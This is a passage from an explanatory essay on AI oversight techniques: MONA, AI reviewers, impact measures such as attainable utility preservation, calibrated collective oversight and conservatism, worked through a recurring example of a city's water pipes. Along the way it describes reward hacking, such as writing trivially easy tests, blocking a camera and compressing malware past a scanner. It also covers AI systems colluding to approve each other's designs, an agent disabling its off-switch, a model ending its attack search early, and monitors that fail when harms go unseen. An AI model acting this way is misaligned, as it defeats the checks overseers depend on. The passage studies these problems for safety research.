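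In theory, this removes the conflict between explaining and scoring well, but Saunders himself lists several problems. The AI earns a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, which makes explaining much harder to learn. For a time, the AI may be able to carry out a deceptive strategy but not explain it well enough for the overseer to recognise it. The method also depends on explanations that apply to a whole class of actions. Explaining why one polymer leaches won't protect the city from another that leaches for a different reason.

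Explanations can also mislead. Farquhar and colleagues would let an AI explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this can make it easier for a single bad action to get a high rating.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

Yudkowsky thinks people won't be able to judge a very powerful AI's proposals at all. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he argues that an AI smarter than people in some domain will consider options that they don't, so they can't foresee all its options (point 28). He also argues that its outputs take effect through the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand, so nobody can inspect an output and determine whether the consequences will be good (point 29).

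Point 30 is about what he calls a *pivotal act*, a step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already perform such an act, the AI's plan for it must depend on facts they don't know, and they won't be able to work out everything the plan would do. He adds that an AI whose actions people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than people in that domain. Later in the list he compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study it for as long as they liked and still not see why the air comes out cold.

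Point 29 applies even without a powerful AI. The New England water departments could inspect their vinyl-lined pipes and knew about the solvent, but they didn't know how much of it would stay in the lining. But as Christiano pointed out to Dai, any action, even a familiar one, has many consequences that people understand and many that they don't. An overseer who demanded full understanding would have to refuse the phosphate too.

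In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano called Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify an AI's proposals probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in practically every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than coming up with one. In the discussion that followed, he gave examples such as computer chips. A good chip is extremely hard to build, but anyone who can run experiments on it can tell whether it is good. Jan Leike made a similar argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk he gave while at OpenAI, where he said that people can choose between smartphones although they could never build one. He acknowledged some exceptions, mainly from cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

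John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he looks around his house at his keyboard, refrigerator and carpet, and expects that close research into almost any of them would show it to be bad in some way he had never thought to check. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He makes the same argument about code from a contractor, since the customer can see the app running but can't easily tell whether it has security holes.

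One commenter replied that research into popular products mostly turns up good features, based on clever ideas that buyers had no time to understand, and that a product doesn't have to be perfect to make buyers' lives better. This is a reasonable defence of shopping for things like keyboards, whose faults are small, but it is less reassuring about drinking water, which can seriously harm people if something is wrong with it.

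The two camps are mostly talking about different things. Christiano's chip and Leike's smartphone are examples of checkable benefits: the chip computes quickly, and the buyer likes the phone. Wentworth's examples are mostly side effects, or faults that nobody put on a checklist, and checking for these can be harder than making the product. Another commenter on Wentworth's post explained that people who make something themselves can stay within what they understand, while people who check someone else's work have to deal with whatever it contains. For example, an engineer who could design a lining from three well-known ingredients may have to learn the chemistry of thirty to check an AI's lining.

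Even so, once somebody suggests a specific problem, testing for it can be fairly easy. If somebody suggests that the lining breaks down in warm water with a lot of chlorine, the city can put a piece of it in warm chlorinated water. The hard part is thinking of the problem, so the overseer needs somebody who is good at that, possibly another AI.

### Keeping the AI within what people can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Having other AI systems help people judge would widen the spotlight. Their training method, MONA, instead keeps the AI inside it by rewarding each step for how useful the overseer expects it to be and ignoring what happens later. This is close to Dai's original proposal.

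In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that it never saw. Under MONA, the measured score was lower and the programs were better. Both versions were scored the same way at each step, and both tried writing easy tests during training. Only ordinary training rewarded the model's test-writing for how easily a later program would pass the tests.

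In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. An agent that blocked the camera first could push in two boxes and score twice. The MONA agent didn't learn to do this, but agents trained to plan further ahead did. The researchers also added random errors to the overseer's foresight. With bigger errors, the agent had to plan a little further ahead to do the task at all, but even with large errors there was a planning distance at which it did the task well and didn't block the camera.

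A real overseer's foresight would have to come from people or from a model trained to imitate them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports an early test of such a model.

| Training method | Runs in which the agent cheated | Runs in which it did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect foresight | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned foresight (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

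The agent with learned foresight never cheated, but it mostly failed to do anything useful. Its training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the result shows little about how well a fully trained version would work.

MONA would be most useful against an AI that learns to get around its checks. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is supposed to make money online and discovers that it can do so by sending out malware. If a scanner catches the malware and ordinary training penalises the agent for it, the agent may learn to compress the files so that the scanner misses them. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by compressing the files, because compression doesn't make them look more useful to the overseer. This is true even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

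MONA helps much less with the city's lining, because it only removes the incentive for plans that need several steps. The researchers concede that it can't prevent a single action that looks good but isn't, and approving a lining is a single action. The leaching is also an unintended side effect, not a way to get a higher score, and the lining's rating stays high because the overseer doesn't foresee it.

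A drawback, which Christiano described to Dai, is that the AI won't learn excellent strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues suggest recovering some of those strategies by letting a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, judge each step for the overseer. They also show how this could go wrong in their loan experiment. Traders in a prediction market might notice that the rewritten application hinted at the applicant's nationality. They would correctly predict a high score and have no reason to mention why, so the overseer would reward the trick. Forecasters paid to predict scores are therefore a poor substitute for a reviewer whose job is to find harms.

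### AI reviewers that look for costs

Leike proposed using language models as this kind of reviewer. A person who reads a large program will miss many of its bugs, but if a model points to a line and an input that makes the program fail, the person can check that quickly. In an experiment he described, people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model, although he called the effect fairly subtle. To measure progress, he suggested planting a flaw in some answers and running a randomised trial to see whether reviewers find it more often with an AI's help. Such a trial tests only for the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, so reviewers who do well in it may still miss a harm that nobody has imagined.

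Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports the most impressive case so far. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for about \$100,000. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cuts the expected work of finding the secret key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes many of the reasons for choosing it.

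This was an innocent case, since the designers didn't know about the weakness. It also involved searching an open-ended list of possible attacks, because a signature scheme is secure only if no attack works, including those nobody has invented. An AI reviewer can therefore find a problem that the proposer never knew about, which informed oversight can't do.

Several details make the result less reassuring for overseers. The model worked as a team of agents, and the first agent to look at the key idea dismissed it as infeasible. A second agent pursued it and found that it worked. In a separate project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, Claude at first refused to look for a better attack on the grounds that there was nothing left to find. It found an improved attack on a weakened version of the cipher only after a researcher repeatedly encouraged it. Had the researcher accepted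 the first answer, it would have looked like a clean review, so overseers should consider that an AI that reports no problems may have hardly searched for them.

Checking the AES attack also took longer than finding it. The model needed about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, although they weren't cryptographers and had to learn the field as they went. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Reviews in general will likewise be easier to check when their claims can be tested directly. A city can quickly test a warning that a lining breaks down in warm water, but it has little way to check a forty-page argument that the lining will slightly raise the rate of some cancer after 2045.

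Another AI could help check such an argument, but somebody would then have to check that AI. Leike gives the example of a bug that can be shown only with a complicated test case, so a person needs a second model to look for mistakes in the test case. He acknowledges that adding reviewers in this way soon leads to tasks where it is hard to know whether to trust the assistant.

Even warnings that are easy to test have to be prioritized. A capable reviewer could list two hundred possible harms of a polymer lining, and somebody has to decide which ten are worth testing.

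The value of a clean review depends on how many harms the reviewer would have caught. Suppose the chance of serious hidden harm is 25%, based on the European figures for innovative drugs, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm.

| Share of serious harms the reviewer finds | Chance of a serious harm after a clean review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 90% | 3% |

If a second reviewer who independently catches 60% of harms also finds none, the 12% would fall to 5%. But if both reviewers are copies of the same model, they may miss the same harms, and the second clean review would then barely lower the 12%.

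A wide search also makes review less reliable. In the earlier example, one design in 10,000 had a disastrous hidden side effect and looked better than everything else. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of these. The chance that a disastrous design gets through is about 1% among 10,000 candidates, but 63% among a million. If one does get through, the AI will probably propose it, because it still has the highest visible benefit. Dai had a related worry that an AI trained hard enough to look good to an overseer will find the flaws in the overseer's judgment, and an AI reviewer has such flaws too.

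In the knowing case, the reviewer and the proposer might also cooperate. Yudkowsky argues, in the same list on MIRI's website, that sufficiently intelligent AI systems could agree to approve each other's designs and share the gains. The reviewer would need goals of its own and great skill at predicting the other system. A city could reduce the risk by paying the reviewer for confirmed reports of harm, since it would then earn nothing by staying silent.

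HAWK's weakness was in its mathematics, so a reviewer could find it by reasoning and calculation alone. But what the lining sheds in its eighth year depends partly on facts about the polymer and the city's water that nobody has measured. A good reviewer might notice that one ingredient resembles a chemical known to break down in chlorine and propose an experiment, but somebody would still have to run it.

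## Impact measures: charging an option for what it changes

A reviewer has to think of a harm before anyone can test for it. An *impact measure* is meant to work without a list of possible harms. It measures how much an option changes the world, and the AI subtracts the result from the option's score.

Arbital's *Low impact* gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink, which might use self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after the cars are painted. Few people would think to put this on a list of forbidden side effects, but a penalty on all change would discourage it, because painting the cars doesn't require the extra replication. A list also stops working when the AI becomes able to affect things its designers never considered. Telling which changes are bad requires knowing a great deal about human values, and proponents of impact measures hope that "change little"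 is a simpler idea for a machine to learn.

Most proposals have the AI maximise

$$r - \lambda\, d(s; s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the state of the world after the action, $s'$ is a reference state called the *baseline*, $d$ measures how far $s$ is from $s'$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $d$.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why a penalty is better than a ban. Breaking a vase while crossing a room is irreversible, but so is breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable penalty weight $\lambda$, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds a robot saves by walking through the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. A very large $\lambda$ would produce something close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which holds every unmentioned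 attribute constant.

### Change compared with what?

The most obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the AI began. But the world changes even without the AI, and this baseline gives the AI a reason to prevent those changes. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent's task was just to reach a certain square. Since eating the sushi can't be undone, agents with this baseline took it off the belt before the customer could eat it.

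The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. In another test, the belt carried a vase towards a fall, and the agent earned a reward for lifting it off. With the inaction baseline, the agent often lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Researchers call this *offsetting*. Arbital's example is an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

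The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent incurs a penalty when it lifts the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. This comparison misses delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact one step later. The usual solution is to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after doing nothing, and compare the two.

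Stepwise inaction also removes the incentive for offsetting that people would want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. A robot driver would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

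The choice of baseline matters to the city with the corroding pipes. Ten years of inaction would leave the pipes much worse, so the inaction baseline would penalize both the phosphate and the polymer lining for preventing that damage. The starting-state baseline would not, but it would also give the AI a reason to stop the city from building new streets.

### Counting what becomes impossible

The measure of change, $d$, also has to be chosen carefully. A simple choice is to check whether the AI could still return to the baseline. But then an agent that has broken one vase already receives the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred would not increase it.

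Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which counts how many states of the world an action puts out of reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks as the journey gets longer, and is 0 if the journey is impossible. If $S$ is the set of all possible states, the measure is

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S}\max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

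Relative reachability measures how much less reachable states become, on average, compared with the baseline. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner made every arrangement with the box elsewhere permanently unreachable, while pushing it sideways did not. Agents penalized for losses in relative reachability took the slightly longer route that kept the box movable.

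The measure still isn't very sensitive to the size of a side effect. Suppose a room has many vases, nothing else in it can change, and we ignore how long it takes to reach each arrangement. Each broken vase halves the number of arrangements that are still possible, so the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, and breaking the hundredth adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give more weight to states that people value. This would help, but it would also require some of the knowledge that an impact measure is supposed to do without.

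The calculation also becomes unmanageable in larger worlds because it compares every state with every other, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measured impact using goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of *auxiliary goals* unrelated to its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but the method penalizes it whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them.

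Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward that the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Let $a_0$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

and the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)$$

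Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a share of everything the agent could have achieved by doing nothing first.

For example, a factory robot has to deliver a part, and a crate is in its way. Its three auxiliary goals are to keep the floor clean, stack crates and fetch tools. The table gives the three $Q$-values for each action. The scale is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24.

| Action | Clean floor | Stack crates | Fetch tools | Penalty | Task reward | Score at λ = 0.67 |
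|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round the crate | 10 | 8 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Shove the crate into a corner | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Take a master key and cut through the office | 12 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |

The robot goes around the crate, although nobody told it not to jam crates into corners. It would push the crate if $\lambda$ were below about 0.44, and do nothing if $\lambda$ were above 36.

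AUP gives the master key a large penalty because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. It counts gains, even though a more able robot could be more useful, because of cases like an AI that expects people to switch it off. Disabling the switch would greatly increase that AI's ability to pursue every goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize it for doing so.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five tiny grid worlds, with auxiliary goals chosen at random. AUP agents that could plan ahead passed all five tests. The relative reachability agent failed two, because it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt in one and disabled its off-switch in the other. The researchers attribute these failures to relative reachability's baseline and to its counting only losses, and they expect it would pass all five tests with AUP's design choices on both points.

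In the crate test, five random goals were enough, probably because an action that ruins the chances of achieving one goal tends to do the same to many others, including whatever people really want. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with any goal that needs a clean floor.

### SafeLife

These grid worlds had only a few dozen states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much harder test and wrote that impact measures such as AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so one careless step can set off a chain of changes across the grid.

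In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded an agent for building grey patterns or removing red ones on a grid. The grid also contained fragile green patterns that did not affect the reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each game with what they would have been if the agent had left them alone.

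The agent had a single auxiliary goal, which nobody designed. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number as large as possible. The agent spent a million steps learning to do this, then 3.9 million learning the real task with the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one that had the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

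| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

In two of the four tasks, the penalty seems to have helped an imperfect agent learn. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance, which may be true of a perfect agent.

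Agents penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state, a cruder penalty than AUP, did better than AUP agents on side effects in two tasks but consistently earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, these agents wandered about and usually earned no reward.

The method was also sensitive to how it was set up. When the final $\lambda$ was 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers. In the main comparison, the agents played the same eight levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but they stayed below those of the agent without a penalty even when every game used a new level. Turner and colleagues warn developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

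### What the measure can see in an unfamiliar option

A new SafeLife level follows the same rules as the old ones, so an agent that has learned the rules can predict roughly what its actions will change, but nobody knows all the rules for a new polymer.

AUP's penalty depends entirely on the $Q$-values, which come from what the AI has learned or can simulate. Suppose the city's AI has three auxiliary goals: a healthy river, cheap pumping and healthy residents. Each has a value of 10 if the city does nothing. The AI predicts that phosphate will feed algae and reduce the value of the river goal to 9, so Option A gets a penalty of 1. If the AI's model doesn't include leaching, it may predict that the lining won't change any of the three values. Option B then gets no penalty, so the impact measure favours the lining.

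The measure is more useful when the AI predicts a harm that the overseer doesn't. If the AI were sure that the lining would leach and reduce the value of the health goal from 10 to 2, Option B's penalty would be 8, even though nobody at the water department had mentioned leaching. But if the AI thought there was only a 5% chance of this harm, the expected value would fall by 0.4, and Option B's penalty would still be smaller than the phosphate's.

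AUP penalizes the size of the average change, not the AI's uncertainty about it. Each $Q$-value is an average over possible futures, so a lining that is equally likely to raise or lower the health goal by 3 leaves that goal's $Q$-value at 10 and gets no penalty.

AUP also measures the AI's own abilities. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner's original proposal, uses them as a proxy for what people can achieve, which would be much harder to define. The proxy works well for off-switches and master keys, but less well for a contaminant that makes residents ill, because the illness need not make the AI less capable unless one of its auxiliary goals involves their health.

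Schimpf and Fluri point out in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that the $Q$-values an AI learns in a simulation may be wrong in the real world, but an AI that learns them in the real world can do damage before it has finished learning. They add that even an AI with perfect knowledge of human values could cause a catastrophe, because it wouldn't know all the consequences of its actions.

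Impact and unfamiliarity are therefore different things, and an option can have either without the other.

| | Small impact | Large impact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Flushing a fire hydrant | Draining a reservoir to repair its dam |
| Unfamiliar | Reading the water meters in a strange order that a computer has worked out | Releasing an engineered microbe into the pipes to eat the deposits |

An accurate impact measure would discourage draining the reservoir, even though engineers know how to do it safely, and would rightly allow the strange meter route. The polymer lining belongs in the bottom row, but nobody knows in which column. The AI's model predicts little change, which puts the lining on the left, and only ten years of use would show whether that is right. A penalty for unfamiliarity itself, a form of conservatism, would be a second barrier for such options.

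### Letting several overseers set the penalty

It is hard to see how anyone would calculate $Q$-values for a modern AI agent that writes software or runs a business. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the $Q$-values with scores from several overseers. They call the method *Calibrated Collective Oversight*. Each overseer $i$ gives every proposed action a score $q_i(s,a)$. An overseer can be a small language model, a simple safety check or an estimate of uncertainty. The penalty is

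$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where $a_0$ is now a cautious default, such as referring the decision to a person. If $U(s,a)$ is the AI's own rating of an action, the system picks the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\Delta(s,a)$.

The overseers don't have to agree about what the AI should do, or be as capable as it is. But the penalty, like AUP's, uses absolute differences, so an action that every overseer considers much better than the default also gets a large penalty.

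Nobody has to guess the right $\lambda$. The operator chooses an acceptable rate of harm, $\alpha$. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta(\text{loss} - \alpha)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ adapts. If $\alpha$ is 10% and $\eta$ is 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.09, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. If one action in ten is harmful, the increases and decreases cancel out.

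Overman and Bayati prove that after $n$ actions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value of $\lambda$ and $\bar\lambda$ is a value high enough to make the system always choose the default. The proof is short. Once $\lambda$ reaches $\bar\lambda$, the system takes only default actions, which cause no loss, so $\lambda$ can't rise any further. And since every loss above the target rate pushes $\lambda$ up, a limit on $\lambda$ is also a limit on the total loss. Nothing in the proof requires the future to resemble the past. But the bound can be loose early on. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1, $\lambda_0$ is 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, it allows 11 percentage points more than the target after 100 actions and about one point more after 1,000.

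Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each checked for one kind of violation, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The loss counted only violations that the player could have avoided. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

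| Rule | Violations in *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations in *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

Violations stayed close to the targets or below them, and much closer than the theorem guarantees. In the first game, the 15% target did not reduce reward, apparently because decent behaviour often earned reward. In the second, it reduced reward by about a fifth. In a separate test on coding tasks, weak overseers also kept a stronger agent's rate of harmful changes close to the target, though the agent solved fewer tasks.

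However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, and its counts determined which action was the default. Any violation it missed would not have raised the loss or $\lambda$, and would not appear in the table.

### When nobody reports the harm

This is a serious weakness when harms are hidden, because $\lambda$ rises only after the system observes a loss. If a harm goes unnoticed, the update rule counts the outcome as a success and *lowers* $\lambda$.

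If people notice only a share $f$ of harmful actions, the system holds the rate of noticed harms at $\alpha$, so the true rate can be as high as $\alpha/f$. With a target of 5% and one harm in five noticed, a quarter of all actions could be harmful while the recorded rate is 5%.

If nobody notices any harm, $\lambda$ keeps falling. In the first MACHIAVELLI game with a 10% target, $\lambda$ peaked at 0.57 on average, and 57 actions in a row without a reported violation would bring it from there to zero. The basic version of the rule lets $\lambda$ fall below zero, which would reward actions for differing from the cautious default. The version used for the coding test keeps $\lambda$ at zero or above.

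Overman and Bayati extend the theorem to imperfect reports. Random errors that average to zero have little effect in the long run. But if reports can be wrong by up to $\sigma$ in any direction, the bound rises by $\sigma$. When a serious harm goes completely unreported, the report is 0 and the truth is 1, so $\sigma$ is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Late reports are less of a problem in theory, because the bound rises by only $D/n$ if every loss comes to light within $D$ actions. That increase is small for a coding agent that makes thousands of changes a week and hears about most bugs within days. But if the city approves one option a month and harms like leaching take eight years to appear, $D$ is 96, and the city would need 9,600 approvals, or 800 years, to bring $D/n$ down to one percentage point.

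The theorem also needs a default that causes no loss. For a city with corroding pipes, doing nothing doesn't qualify, because the pipes can put lead in the water. The theorem further needs at least one overseer to score each risky action differently from the default. If every overseer scores the lining exactly like the default, $\Delta$ is zero and no value of $\lambda$ will stop the lining from being chosen. An overseer who scores how strange an option is would help here, even without knowing what might be wrong with it.

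Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method depends on observing losses and isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. A system with a 5% target would be well within its limit even if it poisoned a city once in a thousand approvals.

### Blocking too much, and missing too much

The most common complaint about impact measures is that they leave an AI unable to do anything useful. In a chaotic world, every action eventually changes a great deal. A robot that crosses a street alters the movement of the air, and so in time the weather. If the measure counts all these changes, it penalizes every action heavily compared with doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful values of $\lambda$ can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers $\lambda$ step by step might go straight from an AI that does nothing to one that does damage.

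*Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes starting with a tiny allowance of impact, raising it slowly and stopping as soon as the AI is useful. The paper acknowledges that nobody can know which new plans a larger allowance will permit until they try it, and that people may be tempted to keep raising it. Calibrated Collective Oversight addresses the complaint better when harms show up quickly, because it finds a workable $\lambda$ from experience.

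Another reply, which Lindner and colleagues take from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of particular futures. Crossing the street changes next year's weather but hardly changes the chance of a hurricane, so the penalty for it should be almost zero. This seems right for weather, but the same method could fail to penalize slow poisoning. A question raised on Arbital is whether an AI that is penalized only for foreseeable effects could release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. A measure that doesn't count small shifts in probability also wouldn't count the harm from the lining in the earlier example, which gave cancer to 1 resident in 10,000.

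People want some large effects, such as replacing every lead pipe in a city or curing cancer. Schimpf and Fluri object that existing impact measures don't distinguish good large effects from bad ones, and so discourage both. Lindner and colleagues give an example where this does direct harm. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the weight of the waste the plant releases. It will choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless waste, and no value of $\lambda$ corrects this.

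The best reply is to use the measure as an alarm. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the AI could ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is high, and Arbital suggests that it could list its largest predicted effects for people to check. The city would then see "replaces all the lead pipes" at the top of the list and approve it. When a commenter made a similar suggestion to Schimpf and Fluri, one of them replied that people might end up deciding nearly everything, because almost every decision involves some conflict, and might not understand the plans they were approving. Both are real problems, but a short list of large effects is still much easier to review than a whole plan. However, the lining would set off the alarm only if the AI predicted the leaching.

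A capable AI might also look for ways to have a large effect while avoiding the penalty. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each can correctly calculate that the result would be the same if it did nothing, so neither is penalised for what they do together. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists other tricks, such as delaying an effect until after the period that the measure covers. It proposes penalising any step that doesn't bring the AI closer to its assigned goal than doing nothing would, on the theory that such tricks always include a step whose only purpose is to reduce the penalty.

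That might catch a deliberate trick, but the lining passes the check without one because installing it does reduce corrosion. If the measure covers only the next five years, leaching that begins in the eighth year adds no penalty.

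## Staying close to what people already do

An impact measure allows the polymer lining if the AI's model predicts that using it will change little. *Conservatism* relies on the fact that nobody has used a lining like this before, which is easier to establish than the lining's effects. A conservative AI penalises or refuses any action unlike those people already know and accept, or refers it to a person.

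### Burritos that happen not to be poisonous

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces conservative concepts with a guessing game. Someone has a kind of number in mind and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 qualify, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", but it also includes −1 and every enormous odd number. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer numbers, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" includes fewer still. A *conservative concept* is a fairly simple rule that includes as little as possible. It can't be a list of the four known cases, because then nothing new would qualify.

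Suppose designers want an AI to make a burrito that is safe to eat, and they show it five burritos and five other things. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, it may make something that fits the rule but contains botulinum toxin. The designers could add a burrito with that toxin to the bad examples, but the AI might still use ricin, or radioactive iodine if they add ricin too, so they are again writing a checklist of hazards.

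But the five good burritos contain none of these poisons, nor any that the designers have never heard of. An AI that stays close to what the five have in common will probably avoid them all, even though nobody told it that burritos shouldn't be poisonous. The best argument for conservatism is that accepted examples contain safety information that nobody wrote down, including some about dangers that nobody knows about.

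The AI can only use this information if it tracks the right features. A poisoned burrito can look just like a safe one, so Arbital proposes that the AI draw its boundary around burritos themselves rather than pictures of them. The examples also have to be as harmless as they seem. For example, an AI trained in 1950 on accepted building materials would have learned to use asbestos.

### Planning with ordinary steps

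Arbital applies the same idea to plans. A conservative planner makes a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, as people usually do, rather than by building nanomachines to assemble one. The AI could look only for plans with few or no unusual steps. Or it could look for the best plan, flag any unusual step and ask a person before going ahead.

Either approach can back up an impact measure that has a loophole, even if nobody has found the loophole. Suppose the impact measure of the AI that has to paint cars pink mistakenly allows a plan that turns all matter within reach into pink cars. Such a plan would include a step like taking stars apart for materials. Nobody has ever done that, so a conservative planner would rule the step out or show it to a person, who would presumably say no.

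In the city's case, a planner limited to ordinary steps would choose the phosphate. One that flags unusual steps would propose the lining, with a note that no water system has used this polymer. The note doesn't identify what might go wrong, and a city that wants the savings may approve the lining anyway. Arbital concedes that flagging has all the usual problems of asking people to check things. Ruling out unusual steps doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it excludes good new linings along with bad ones.

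Arbital also warns that a powerful search might find a dangerous option that still counts as ordinary. It suggests treating an option as unusual if it is the only ordinary-looking one with the special property the AI is searching for. This rule would flag a lining that looks conventional but lasts ten times longer than all the others, even though the city was hoping for a lining like that.

### Christiano's objections

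In the comments on the article, Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make whatever is most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like thing possible. Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that this was the same as being conservative. If the bad examples were stale and the good ones fresh, the AI might be most confident of success if it removed every trace of staleness, and so make something strange. It might even find an object whose appearance tricks people into feeling certain it is a burrito.

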